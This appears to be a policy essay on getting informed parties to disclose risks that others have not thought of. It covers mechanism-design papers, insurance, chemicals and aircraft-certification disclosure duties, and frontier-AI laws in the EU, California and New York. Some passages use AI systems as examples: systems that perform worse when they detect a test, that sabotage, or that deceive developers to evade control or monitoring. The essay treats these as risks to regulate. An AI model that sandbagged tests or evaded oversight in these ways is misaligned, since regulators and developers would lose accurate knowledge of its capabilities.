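Rewarding bidders for raising awareness may lead them to raise irrelevant possibilities. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness”*, give the example of a bidder who reports that he values an object at 1 and that there may or may not be life on Mars. His rival, who values the object at 2, had not thought about Mars. The mediator announces the possibility, and the rival repeats her bid with a mention of Mars and wins. The first bidder gets a reward of 1 because he alone raised awareness to its final level and, with other values, could have made a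 profit of 1 before anyone mentioned Mars. The rival pays 2 instead of the 1 she would otherwise have paid.

Pram and Schipper reply that such remarks never change who gets the object, but they concede that the payments are a concern and that participants could be overloaded with disclosures. They therefore modify the rule to give no reward for a new possibility that changes neither the available outcomes nor what any outcome could be worth to anybody. Mars then earns nothing, the winner pays 1, and honesty is still the best strategy. They also warn against being too strict, because something that looks irrelevant to the person who knows it may matter in combination with what somebody else knows.

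The modified rule excludes only possibilities that could not matter to anyone, so raising one that might have mattered still earns the reward, even if it doesn't matter in the case at hand.

### One expert and no money

Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, studies a mechanism without payments for a decision maker with a single expert. For example, an investor chooses among three assets with a broker's help. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, but the investor hasn't thought of exchange rates and knows only each asset's average value. The broker prefers assets that pay him more commission.

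| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investor, favourable rate** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Investor, unfavourable rate** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Broker, either way** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If he says nothing, she picks B, which gives her 3 on average and him 2. If he tells her about exchange rates, she can write a contract that depends on them. She would choose A when the rate is favourable and B when it is not. That would give her 5 and him 1, so he says nothing.

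Now suppose she commits to B unless he agrees to replace it. After he tells her about exchange rates, she looks for the contract that is best for her among those that leave him with at least 2. This is C when the rate is favourable and B otherwise. She gets 4 and he gets 3, so both gain. (Piermont's text prints a different contract here, but by the payoffs in the table it would give her only 2.)

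In an iterated revelation mechanism, this step repeats. The expert reveals something, the decision maker proposes a new contract, and the expert accepts it or keeps the old one. The process ends when he rejects a proposal or has nothing more to reveal. The expert often reveals things gradually. If the investor hadn't thought of asset B either, she would start with A, which gives her 2 and him nothing. He would get 1 by revealing everything at once, but 3 by revealing B first and exchange rates afterwards, because revealing B first raises his fallback to 2.

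Piermont proves that this method lets a decision maker reach any outcome she could reach through voluntary disclosure under any rules. She never has to describe a contract before she can conceive of it. To get the best worst-case guarantee, she should propose at each step whatever is best for her, as if the expert had nothing left to reveal. She could try to weaken his position by offering him poor contracts early on, but she would be stuck with one of them if he had nothing to add.

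Without the commitment, full disclosure is not guaranteed, and Piermont doubts that a politician drafting a law could credibly give a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft.

The method also fails when each side knows of an option the other doesn't. Suppose the default gives both of them nothing. The decision maker knows of an option that gives her 1 and the expert 2, and the expert knows of another that gives her 2 and him 1. If both speak, the rules must pick one of the two options. Whoever gets 1 would have got 2 by staying silent, because the other option would then have been the only improvement available. Without money to compensate that person, no rule can be efficient and also make both of them speak.

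### An arbitrator for design flaws

Herweg and Schmidt (2020), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study a buyer who suspects that her design has flaws but doesn't know what they are. A seller who spots one has good reason to hide it, because he can bid low, win the contract, and reveal the flaw when the buyer can no longer turn to anyone else. He can't sell her the information beforehand, because he would have to say what the flaw is to prove that it exists, and then she would no longer need to pay.

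In a 2018 version of the paper, Herweg and Schmidt cite the Big Dig, a Boston highway project where $1.1 billion of unplanned costs came from more than 3,200 cases in which design flaws forced a renegotiation. They admit that most of the evidence for deliberate concealment is anecdotal, since no contractor will confess to it. Their best example is Berlin's new airport. After winning the contract, the builder of several escalators pointed out that the plans made them two feet too short. The airport refused to pay the higher price for a correction, so the builder installed the escalators as planned and added three steps to reach the floor.

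The proposed remedy has two stages. Sellers first report flaws to an independent arbitrator, who checks each one and estimates the cost of correcting it now and the cost of correcting it later. If only one seller reports a flaw, he receives the extra profit he would have made by hiding it, winning the auction, and renegotiating. If both report it, neither receives anything. The buyer then corrects the design and holds an ordinary second-price auction.

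For example, suppose a flaw would cost the buyer 30 if nobody fixed it, and that fixing it costs 10 before the contract is signed and 14 afterwards. A late repair creates a surplus of 16. If the two sides would split this equally, the seller could expect 8 from hiding the flaw, so that is his reward. The buyer pays 18 for the repair and the reward together, compared with 22 if the flaw had come up later. (This ignores the lower bid that a seller might make in the hope of renegotiating.)

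Herweg and Schmidt's mechanism doesn't require the buyer to have a list of possible flaws, but any expert in the industry must be able to recognize a flaw once someone points it out. Pram and Schipper's mechanism needs no arbitrator, because participants work out for themselves how new possibilities affect them. Pram and Schipper also object that Herweg and Schmidt carry over an equilibrium from a setting where everyone is fully aware, without checking each seller's incentives from that seller's own, possibly limited, point of view.

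An arbitrator has one clear advantage over a general reward for awareness: he can refuse to reward sellers for raising irrelevant possibilities, such as life on Mars, that could not have led to renegotiation. But sellers may have to spend money to find flaws, and Herweg and Schmidt show that the buyer must pay them more if she wants them to search for flaws as well as report them.

### Guarding against actions nobody has named

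In a different approach, the economist Gabriel Carroll in 2015 modeled a principal who knows some of her agent's possible actions, suspects there are others, and doesn't try to find out what they are. She looks for the contract that guarantees her the most whatever those other actions turn out to be. Carroll showed that this contract is linear, meaning the agent receives a fixed share of what he produces.

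Sharing the output with the agent protects the principal because he will take an action she doesn't know about only if it pays him at least as much as the one she does. For example, the agent might have one known action, which produces 100 and costs him 25. If she gives him half the output, he can be sure of 50 − 25 = 25. Any unknown action he prefers must then produce at least 50 on average, so her half is at least 25. No other share guarantees her more.

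According to *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, the result holds only if the agent has no action, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. The agenda treats an AI system as the agent and aims to allow for such actions. It raises the question of which contract would be best if they were possible.

The contract gave the principal a guarantee only because the worst possible result was zero. Suppose the example also includes an unknown action that costs the agent nothing and produces 100 nine times out of ten, but causes a loss of 1,000 the tenth time. The agent gets half of any gain and can't pay for any loss. He expects 45 from this action, so he takes it, and the principal expects to lose 55.

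### A regulator in the buyer's place

As an analogy, suppose that the regulator acts on behalf of outsiders whom an AI system might harm. The developer would gain 50 from releasing the system, and the regulator expects the release to cause 10 of harm. She would expect 80 if she were aware that systems may perform worse when they detect a test.

When the regulator and one developer are the only participants in Pram and Schipper's mechanism, a developer that stays silent releases the system, pays 10 for the expected harm, and keeps 40. If it reports the risk, the efficient outcome is not to release the system, and it earns nothing before the reward. The reward must therefore be at least 40, and could be far more, because the formula uses the most that any developer in its position might have made. With no one to share the cost, the regulator has to pay all of it, so the public would pay the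 developer its best possible profit to learn that the system was too dangerous to release. The no-deficit result doesn't help, because it counts the regulator's payment as income. The regulator would owe nothing if several developers reported the risk at the same time, but a single developer is always the sole discoverer.

Becoming aware of a risk is also different from knowing how large it is. Pram and Schipper assume that once participants are aware of a possibility, they immediately know what each outcome is worth to them, and they name this as a shortcoming. The regulator would not know, because whether this particular system behaves differently in tests is a fact about the developer's product. The developer's private information then affects the regulator's valuation in the ordinary way, which is the case that Jehiel and Moldovanu's result covers. The reward would make her aware that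 the system might behave differently in tests, but she would still not know whether it does. She could then demand evidence and treat silence with suspicion, as an aware buyer does.

Piermont's method suits a regulator with one developer and no budget, but it requires her to promise that disclosure will never leave the developer worse off. The developer could tell her about test detection and then reject every new condition that would leave it worse off. She would have to let the original permission stand, knowing it was dangerous. Piermont's model excludes this case by assuming that new possibilities never change the value of contracts the decision maker could already describe. The promise might still be worthwhile for risks that the developer can remove with little loss, or where the regulator has something else to offer.

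Herweg and Schmidt's arbitrator could handle a defect that an outside expert can reproduce. This would cover a system that demonstrably scores lower when it detects a test, but not a warning about something that may happen only after millions of people use the system. The arbitrator would also have to estimate what the developer would have earned by hiding the defect, which might again be the whole value of the product.

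Rewards would also encourage developers to pad their reports. A developer could list dozens of conceivable risks. Pram and Schipper's modified rule requires the regulator to show that a risk could not possibly matter, which it could seldom do. An arbitrator who pays only for defects in the system at hand would reject most of the padding, but also any true warning that nobody can yet confirm.

Carroll's approach doesn't require disclosures, so it doesn't have to pay for them. A regulator could imitate it by making the developer bear a share of any harm that occurs, including harm she never thought of. This protects outsiders only up to what the developer can pay, so it is weakest for the largest harms.

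All the mechanisms that elicit awareness leave the informed party at least as well off as if it had kept quiet. Legislators can instead require the informed party to volunteer important information and punish silence, which costs the public much less if someone can later prove what the silent party knew.

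## Duties to volunteer information in insurance, chemicals and aircraft certification

A law against silence can take two forms. A duty to answer requires the informed party to respond truthfully to whatever the other side asks, so the other side has to think of the question. An open-ended duty to disclose requires the informed party to work out what information is important and volunteer it, even if nobody asks. Only an open-ended duty could help the hypothetical regulator learn about q, the risk that has never occurred to her. The judges, legislators and officials in the three cases below did not use the theory of unawareness, so the comparisons with it are inferences.

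### A fort that any merchant could have asked about

The classic English statement of an open-ended duty to disclose comes from a dispute over insurance on a fort. In 1759 Roger Carter was in charge of Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post in Sumatra, where he kept a private stock of goods. Britain and France were at war, and he wrote to his brother in London asking for insurance. In May 1760 the underwriter Charles Boehm agreed to pay £10,000 if a foreign enemy took the fort during the year ending that October. The historian Robin Pearson recounts in *Carter v Boehm* that the French had already taken it in April, though the news would take months to arrive.

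Boehm refused to pay because Carter had kept back what he knew. The ship that carried Carter's request for insurance also carried a letter in which he told the Company that the fort could not hold out against the French. With it went a report that the French had considered attacking the fort in 1758 and dropped the plan. In the law report, reproduced as vLex's *Carter v Boehm*, the broker who arranged the policy admitted that he didn't think Boehm would have touched it if he had seen Carter's letters. (The law report gives the two brothers each other's names.)

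A jury of merchants found for Carter all the same, and in 1766 Lord Mansfield's court refused Boehm a new trial. *French attack heralds hallmark of British law*, published by AILA, an association of insurance lawyers, quotes Mansfield's principle that good faith forbids either side to draw the other into a bargain by "concealing what he privately knows", but that either may be "innocently silent" about matters open to both. *Carter v Boehm*, a digest of the case, includes an extract in which he adds that the insured need not mention what the underwriter ought to know or has waived being told.

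Boehm was uncertain how strong the fort was, but he was aware of the question. Anybody who insures a fort against capture can ask how strong it is, and Carter's lawyers argued that every merchant on the London exchange knew the answer. The abandoned French plan was harder to guess at, but Boehm could still have asked for the latest news of the French. So Carter won despite his silence, even though the case made the duty to volunteer information famous.

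Parliament later wrote the duty into the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, and the courts applied most of the same principles to other kinds of insurance. Under section 18, anyone seeking insurance must disclose every material circumstance that he knows, or ought to know in the ordinary course of business. A circumstance is material if it "would influence the judgment of a prudent insurer" in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk. If he omits one, the insurer may avoid the contract, which means treating it as if it had never existed and refusing every claim.

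This leaves it entirely to the insured to think of what the insurer should ask. It protects even an insurer who has never thought of the danger, because the insured must disclose whatever a prudent insurer would want to know, whether or not the actual insurer asks. The Act exempts anything that reduces the risk, unless the insurer asks about it. The insurer loses little from this exemption because the insured, like the seller with the better feature, already has a reason to mention good news.

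### When the person with the duty is the unaware one

Mrs Lambert insured her family's jewellery with the Co-operative Insurance Society, which didn't ask about her husband's criminal convictions. She didn't mention them. When she claimed £311 for lost jewellery, the insurer avoided the policy, and the Court of Appeal held in 1975 that it was entitled to do so. The Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* explains that the insurer had this right even though a person in her position would not have realised that the convictions mattered.

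This case reverses the regulator's problem. The insurer knew that convictions bear on the risk of theft or fraud, and was only unaware of the convictions in this case. Mrs Lambert knew about them but may never have connected them with insuring jewellery. The law required her to think of a question that the insurer could have printed on a form.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, objected that most consumers did not know the duty existed and had little idea what would influence a prudent insurer. Insurers could refuse claims from people who had acted honestly and reasonably, including claims the insurers would have paid had they known everything. The original reason for the duty had also weakened. According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, the old rules were meant to protect a young industry from exploitation by its customers.

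The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* therefore replaced the consumer's duty to volunteer information with a duty to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything, so insurers now have to ask for the information they want. When deciding whether a consumer took reasonable care, a court may consider how clear and specific the insurer's questions were. If a question was clear and specific, the court presumes that the consumer knew the subject mattered to the insurer.

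The penalty now depends on the consumer's state of mind:

- If the misstatement was honest and reasonable, the insurer must pay.
- If it was careless, the insurer gets the position it would have had with a correct answer. Suppose it charged £100 and would have charged £125. It then pays 80 percent of the claim.
- If it was deliberate or reckless, the insurer may refuse all claims and can usually keep the premiums.

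An insurer that has never thought of a new danger now bears the cost. This seems tolerable in a consumer market because the insurer sells the same policy many times. If it learns from a surprising claim that it failed to ask about something, it can add the question to next year's form. A regulator can't count on learning with so little harm if the first surprise might be a disaster.

### Businesses must still speak up, or at least give notice

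*Insurance Contract Law* (2014), by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, kept an open-ended duty on businesses to volunteer information. The Commissions reasoned that a business often knows more about its risks than the insurer does, and that the duty lets the market cover large and unusual risks efficiently. But they found that the duty was working badly. The insured had to "look into the mind of a hypothetical prudent insurer", and anxious firms responded with "data dumps", masses of unsorted documents. Insurers could ask nothing and investigate only when a claim arrived, which the Commissions called "underwriting at claims stage".

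In a 2010 survey of corporate risk managers, 31 percent said an insurer had raised non-disclosure against them in the previous five years. The worst problems arose at companies with a turnover of £50 million or more, although the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had expected small firms to suffer most. Small firms fared better because they usually fill in a form with specific questions, while large firms have to work out for themselves what to present.

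Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business owes the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk". It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough to put a prudent insurer on notice that further enquiries are needed to reveal those circumstances. The presentation must be reasonably clear and accessible.

The second route comes close to a duty to raise awareness. Suppose a warehouse owner tells an insurer that he has begun storing a new type of battery and the fire brigade has asked him to change how he stacks them. He hasn't described the danger, but a prudent insurer would know what to ask next. Li, Peitz and Zhao's milder rule, under which a firm had to reveal a harmful ingredient but not the amount, worked similarly.

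A hint is useful to an insurer only if it prompts her to ask a question, but the *Insurance Act 2015* tests whether it would prompt a prudent insurer to ask, rather than the one who received it. An underwriter who is less aware than a prudent insurer may miss the hint and lose her remedy. If the danger is entirely new, there may be no established practice for judging what prudence requires. Under the Act's official notes, an overly brief or cryptic presentation is not expected to be enough, so the insured probably has to explain more when the danger is less familiar.

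The Act also covers some things the insured doesn't know. He must make a reasonable search of the information available to him, and the law treats him as knowing a fact if he suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. An insurer has a remedy even for an innocent breach if it can show it would have acted differently without the breach. But it can no longer refuse every claim automatically. The remedy is proportionate, as it is for consumers, unless the breach was deliberate or reckless.

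### PFOA and the duty to report substantial risks

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This duty applies even if the agency has not asked for the information and has never heard of the danger. The company is exempt only if it actually knows that the agency has already been adequately informed.

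The best-known case concerns PFOA, a synthetic chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 in connection with Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In December 2005, EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, so what follows is the agency's account.

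In 1981, DuPont obtained blood samples from pregnant workers and their babies that showed PFOA crossing the human placenta, but it did not report the results to the EPA. The EPA learned of them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water. In its memorandum on its settlement with DuPont, the EPA calls the data highly significant because it had previously seen PFOA cross the placenta only in laboratory animals.

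So the agency was aware that PFOA might cross the placenta in humans, since anyone who has seen this happen in animals can ask the same question about people. It lacked the human data, but DuPont was ready to argue that this was a very small gap, because the company had submitted similar animal data and regarded the human results as only confirming it.

In May 1997 the agency did request "known toxicological information" about PFOA, using its powers under the plant's hazardous-waste permit. DuPont replied a month later with some information but left out the 1981 results. The request was broad enough to cover them, although nobody at the agency knew they existed. It failed because a partial answer looked like a complete one, not because of unawareness. The agency confirmed the omission only in 2004, when it checked the permit records against Bilott's documents.

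The allegation about drinking water comes closest to real unawareness. The agency alleged that by late 1991 DuPont had found PFOA in local water at more than 1 part per billion, the guideline the company had drawn up that year, and had decided not to report it. The agency was aware that chemicals can get into tap water, but it may have had no reason to think of PFOA.

The agency had tried to provide for that in its 1978 guidance, which listed the kinds of information companies should report. One was "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution in environmental media", and another was harmful effects "heretofore unknown" to the agency's head. Like the quantifier in Board and Chung's model of unawareness, these phrases refer to whatever the agency has not thought of, without naming it.

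But the category best suited to an unaware regulator was also the hardest to enforce. Officials found the first phrase too unclear to apply. In June 1991 they suspended that part of the guidance, partly for fear that companies would report too much, but insisted that the statutory duty still applied. They didn't issue a final replacement until 2003. In the meantime, they promised not to seek penalties from companies over certain older contamination data. DuPont argued that this promise covered its water tests. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the document that contained the promise, and sent the question to a hearing that the settlement made unnecessary.

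At the statutory maximum of $25,000 a day, later $27,500, the penalty for not reporting the 1981 results for nearly twenty years would have been $183.8 million. The agency doubted that it could collect this much. A judge might have cut the figure to $6.1 million by finding that the silence hadn't directly disrupted the agency's work. A five-year time limit might have cut it to $16.6 million or barred the claim entirely. DuPont paid $10.25 million for all eight alleged violations, which is less than 6 percent of the maximum for the first one, or about $1,400 for each day that the 1981 results went unreported.

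It was still the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, and EPA says companies sent in significantly more reports after it filed the case in 2004. Some of these reports did not show a substantial risk, and companies submitted them only for information.

An earlier programme shows that the number of studies companies report is a poor guide to whether a reporting duty is working. In 1991 the agency invited companies to search their files for unreported studies. Each company would pay $6,000 for most studies and $15,000 for those on human effects, up to a total of $1 million. DuPont listed or submitted 1,380 studies and would have owed $8.4 million without the cap. The judge observed that the cap may have encouraged companies to report too much, because once they reached it, reporting further studies cost nothing and protected them from later penalties. The agency received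 more than a thousand documents from DuPont but did not get the placenta results until 2001.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

American aircraft certification relied mainly on a duty to answer the regulator's questions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety requirements, and the manufacturer shows that its design meets them. The agency chooses which parts of that work to examine itself and delegates much of the rest to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA therefore has to notice what deserves a closer look. A manufacturer that deceives it mainly risks prosecution for fraud.

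Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, without a command from the pilots. Boeing at first intended it only for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died in total.

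According to a June 2020 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system, so the agency gave it no special attention. When Boeing made the software more powerful, it submitted no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not. In a second report, in February 2021, the Inspector General concluded that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

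A House of Representatives committee found evidence that Boeing had deliberately described MCAS in modest terms. Its September 2020 report cites notes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees thought that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not disclose this. The committee accepted that no rule had required Boeing to do so, and saw this as a reason to create one.

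Very little of this was unawareness in the strict sense. The FAA knew that MCAS existed and could have asked how far it moved the tail, at what speeds, and what would happen if a sensor failed. The engineers who had not heard about the revision had an outdated answer rather than no answer. An agency also consists of many players. Some of the FAA's staff knew about the change and others needed to know, but nobody had the job of pooling what everyone was aware of, as Pram and Schipper's mediator does.

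In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines and about a tenth as a criminal fine. In return, prosecutors deferred the charge.

Prosecutors also charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner. They alleged that he discovered in November 2016 that MCAS worked at low speeds, and kept this from the FAA so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. But he messaged a colleague at the time that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, and his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud at trial. The acquittal doesn't explain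 why the FAA's training officials weren't told, but his message suggests that for several months they relied on a man who didn't know about the change himself.

The case against Boeing ended without a conviction. The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement that required no guilty plea, and in November the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

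Congress had meanwhile changed the rule with a law of December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the workings and failure modes of any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. This moves part of the burden to the manufacturer, but the law's most specific wording describes the system that had just caused two crashes.

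### Choosing who has to think of the question

It makes sense to put the burden of raising an issue on the side more likely to think of it. A home insurer knows better than its customers what affects its claims, so it should ask. A chemical company with its own blood tests knows more about the results than an agency that has never seen them, so it should disclose them. In the example of the regulator and test detection, the developer is more like the chemical company.

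The two duties also overlap more than their definitions suggest. The request for "known toxicological information" was a question, but it worked like an open-ended duty within one subject, because it covered results that the agency had never heard of. The regulator could ask for everything the developer knows about how its system behaves during tests. That request would cover q even if she had never thought of q, as long as she had thought of tests as a subject. "What else should I have asked?" is broader, but a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had answered it properly.

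Whichever duty she chooses, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from silence. In the earlier illustration, a developer gained 40 by keeping quiet about q. Suppose the regulator threatens a penalty F instead of offering a reward, and the chance that someone later proves what the developer knew is π. The threat works if

π × F ≥ 40

If the chance of proof is one in four, the penalty must be at least 160. If she expects to collect only 6 percent of the maximum, as in the DuPont settlement, the maximum would have to be about 2,700. The threat also depends on evidence, which Bilott found in DuPont's files. A developer that discussed a risk only in conversation would leave much less to find.

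A duty to volunteer information can also discourage the informed party from learning more. Section 8(e) applies once a company "obtains" information, so a company that never runs the blood test has nothing to report. British insurance law partly addresses this problem by requiring a reasonable search, but the search covers only information already available to the insured and does not require new experiments. If the developer has never tested whether its system behaves differently when it detects a test, the regulator learns nothing about that behavior from an open-ended duty to disclose unless a separate rule requires the developer to run that test.

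## What AI disclosure laws ask developers to report

A developer that never runs a test has no result to disclose, so a disclosure law must also specify what developers have to look for. Three sets of rules try to do this for the most advanced AI models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to these models since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing it. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has been enacted but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), which verified the text on October 24, 2026.

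All three laws require developers to answer specific questions and report certain incidents. Only the EU's rules also require them to find and report risks that nobody has listed.

### California's list of dangers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

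The law names some of the information that developers must report. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework that explains how they handle ten topics, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

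Nearly everything therefore depends on what "catastrophic risk" means. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But the model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
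- evading the control of its developer or user

The law also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can require a report before any harm has occurred.

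SB 53 has no equivalent of the open-ended duties in insurance and chemicals law. In its closest provision, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in what they publish.

The California Legislature decided which dangers the law covers, and each large developer sets its own thresholds for them. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to, but no agency is responsible for checking whether the list of dangers is too short.

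### New York's wider powers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). When she signed the act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's.

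The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding.

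The larger difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency", and from 2028 it must recommend any updates to the law each year. New York therefore gives the regulator an open-ended power, but it doesn't require developers to report whatever risks they know of. An official who had never thought of a particular risk could still use that power to require reports of any severe risk outside the list, but she would first have to suspect that the list was incomplete.

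### The EU's kinds of harm

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidance describes such risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to *Recital 114* in the Act's preamble, providers of these models should test them and "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". That wording does not specify a weapon, crime or other way the harm could occur.

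The Code of Practice is more detailed than the Act, but it is voluntary, and a provider may comply with the Act in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory commits to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model" through a structured process, developing scenarios for each risk, and deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The signatory describes this work in a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and keeps the report up to date. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay".

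ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories draw up their list of risks from broad types, including risks to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. These are kinds of harm, whereas California's list consists of ways a model might cause harm. A provider can recognize a threat to public health even if the people who wrote the Code never imagined how it would arise.

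The Code also expects providers to look for risks. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including after release. An example framework based on the Code, from the evaluation group METR (2025), includes "open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". By contrast, Section 8(e) of the American chemicals law doesn't require companies to look for risks.

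Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may also request a provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* also lists the Commission's powers to evaluate models directly and to receive a scientific panel's alerts about systemic risks.

A request under Article 91 must "specify what information is required". A regulator who doesn't know what she is missing can meet this requirement by specifying a subject instead of a risk, as the American chemicals agency did when it asked DuPont about PFOA. She could ask for every risk to public health that the provider considered while assessing the model, including those it decided not to report. This is an inference from the wording, and a provider might contest such a request as too broad. If the request were valid, the provider could face a fine for an incomplete answer.

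| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force (the Code is voluntary) | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| **Deadline for incidents** | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
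| **Whistleblowers** | A separate EU directive | Protection for safety staff | No provision |
| **Duty to find unlisted risks** | Yes, if they are systemic | No | No, but the office may add requirements |

The state penalties apply only to large developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Suppose such a developer could gain $10 million by keeping quiet about a risk it had a duty to report. A $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if discovery were certain. A €15 million fine would deter it if the chance of proof were at least two thirds, treating a euro as a dollar.

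### One unlisted risk under each law

Risk q, that a system performs worse when it detects a test, no longer works as an example of a risk that regulators have never heard of. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) told governments that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Any official who has read this can ask every developer about q.

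A different risk, r, makes a better test. Suppose that many hospitals use the same model to decide how much medicine to order. In an internal test, its developer finds that one unusual price report makes every copy of the model cut its orders for the same drug in the same week. The developer estimates that the shortage could kill more than 50 people. Nobody has been hurt yet, and no official has thought of the problem. Researchers have long worried about identical systems failing together, but the example is only meant to test what the laws cover. The developer is large, and its model is above every computing threshold.

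**California.** The risk is large enough to be catastrophic, but the model isn't helping with a weapon, committing anything like a crime or evading anyone's control. It is making mistakes when it orders medicine for people who asked it to. The developer may therefore leave r out of its framework, its published report and its quarterly summaries. This omission doesn't violate the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because silence about r is not such a statement.

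Even if the shortage happened and people died, the developer would probably have no incident to report. A prosecutor could argue that this was a "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define, but the argument seems weak if the model was doing the task its users gave it.

One way round this is through the developer's own framework. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its published framework, so a promise to assess *all* severe risks might require it to deal with r. But a developer that expected this would have a reason to promise less.

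An employee who wanted to warn the state might also lack legal protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that there is a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An analyst who studied hospital orders might not count as such staff, and r is not a catastrophic risk. California's general protection for people who report legal violations still applies, but the developer hasn't violated SB 53 by keeping quiet.

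In New York, the answer will be the same from January 2027, because the definitions are the same. The developer would have to report r only if the new office had already used its power to ask for more information.

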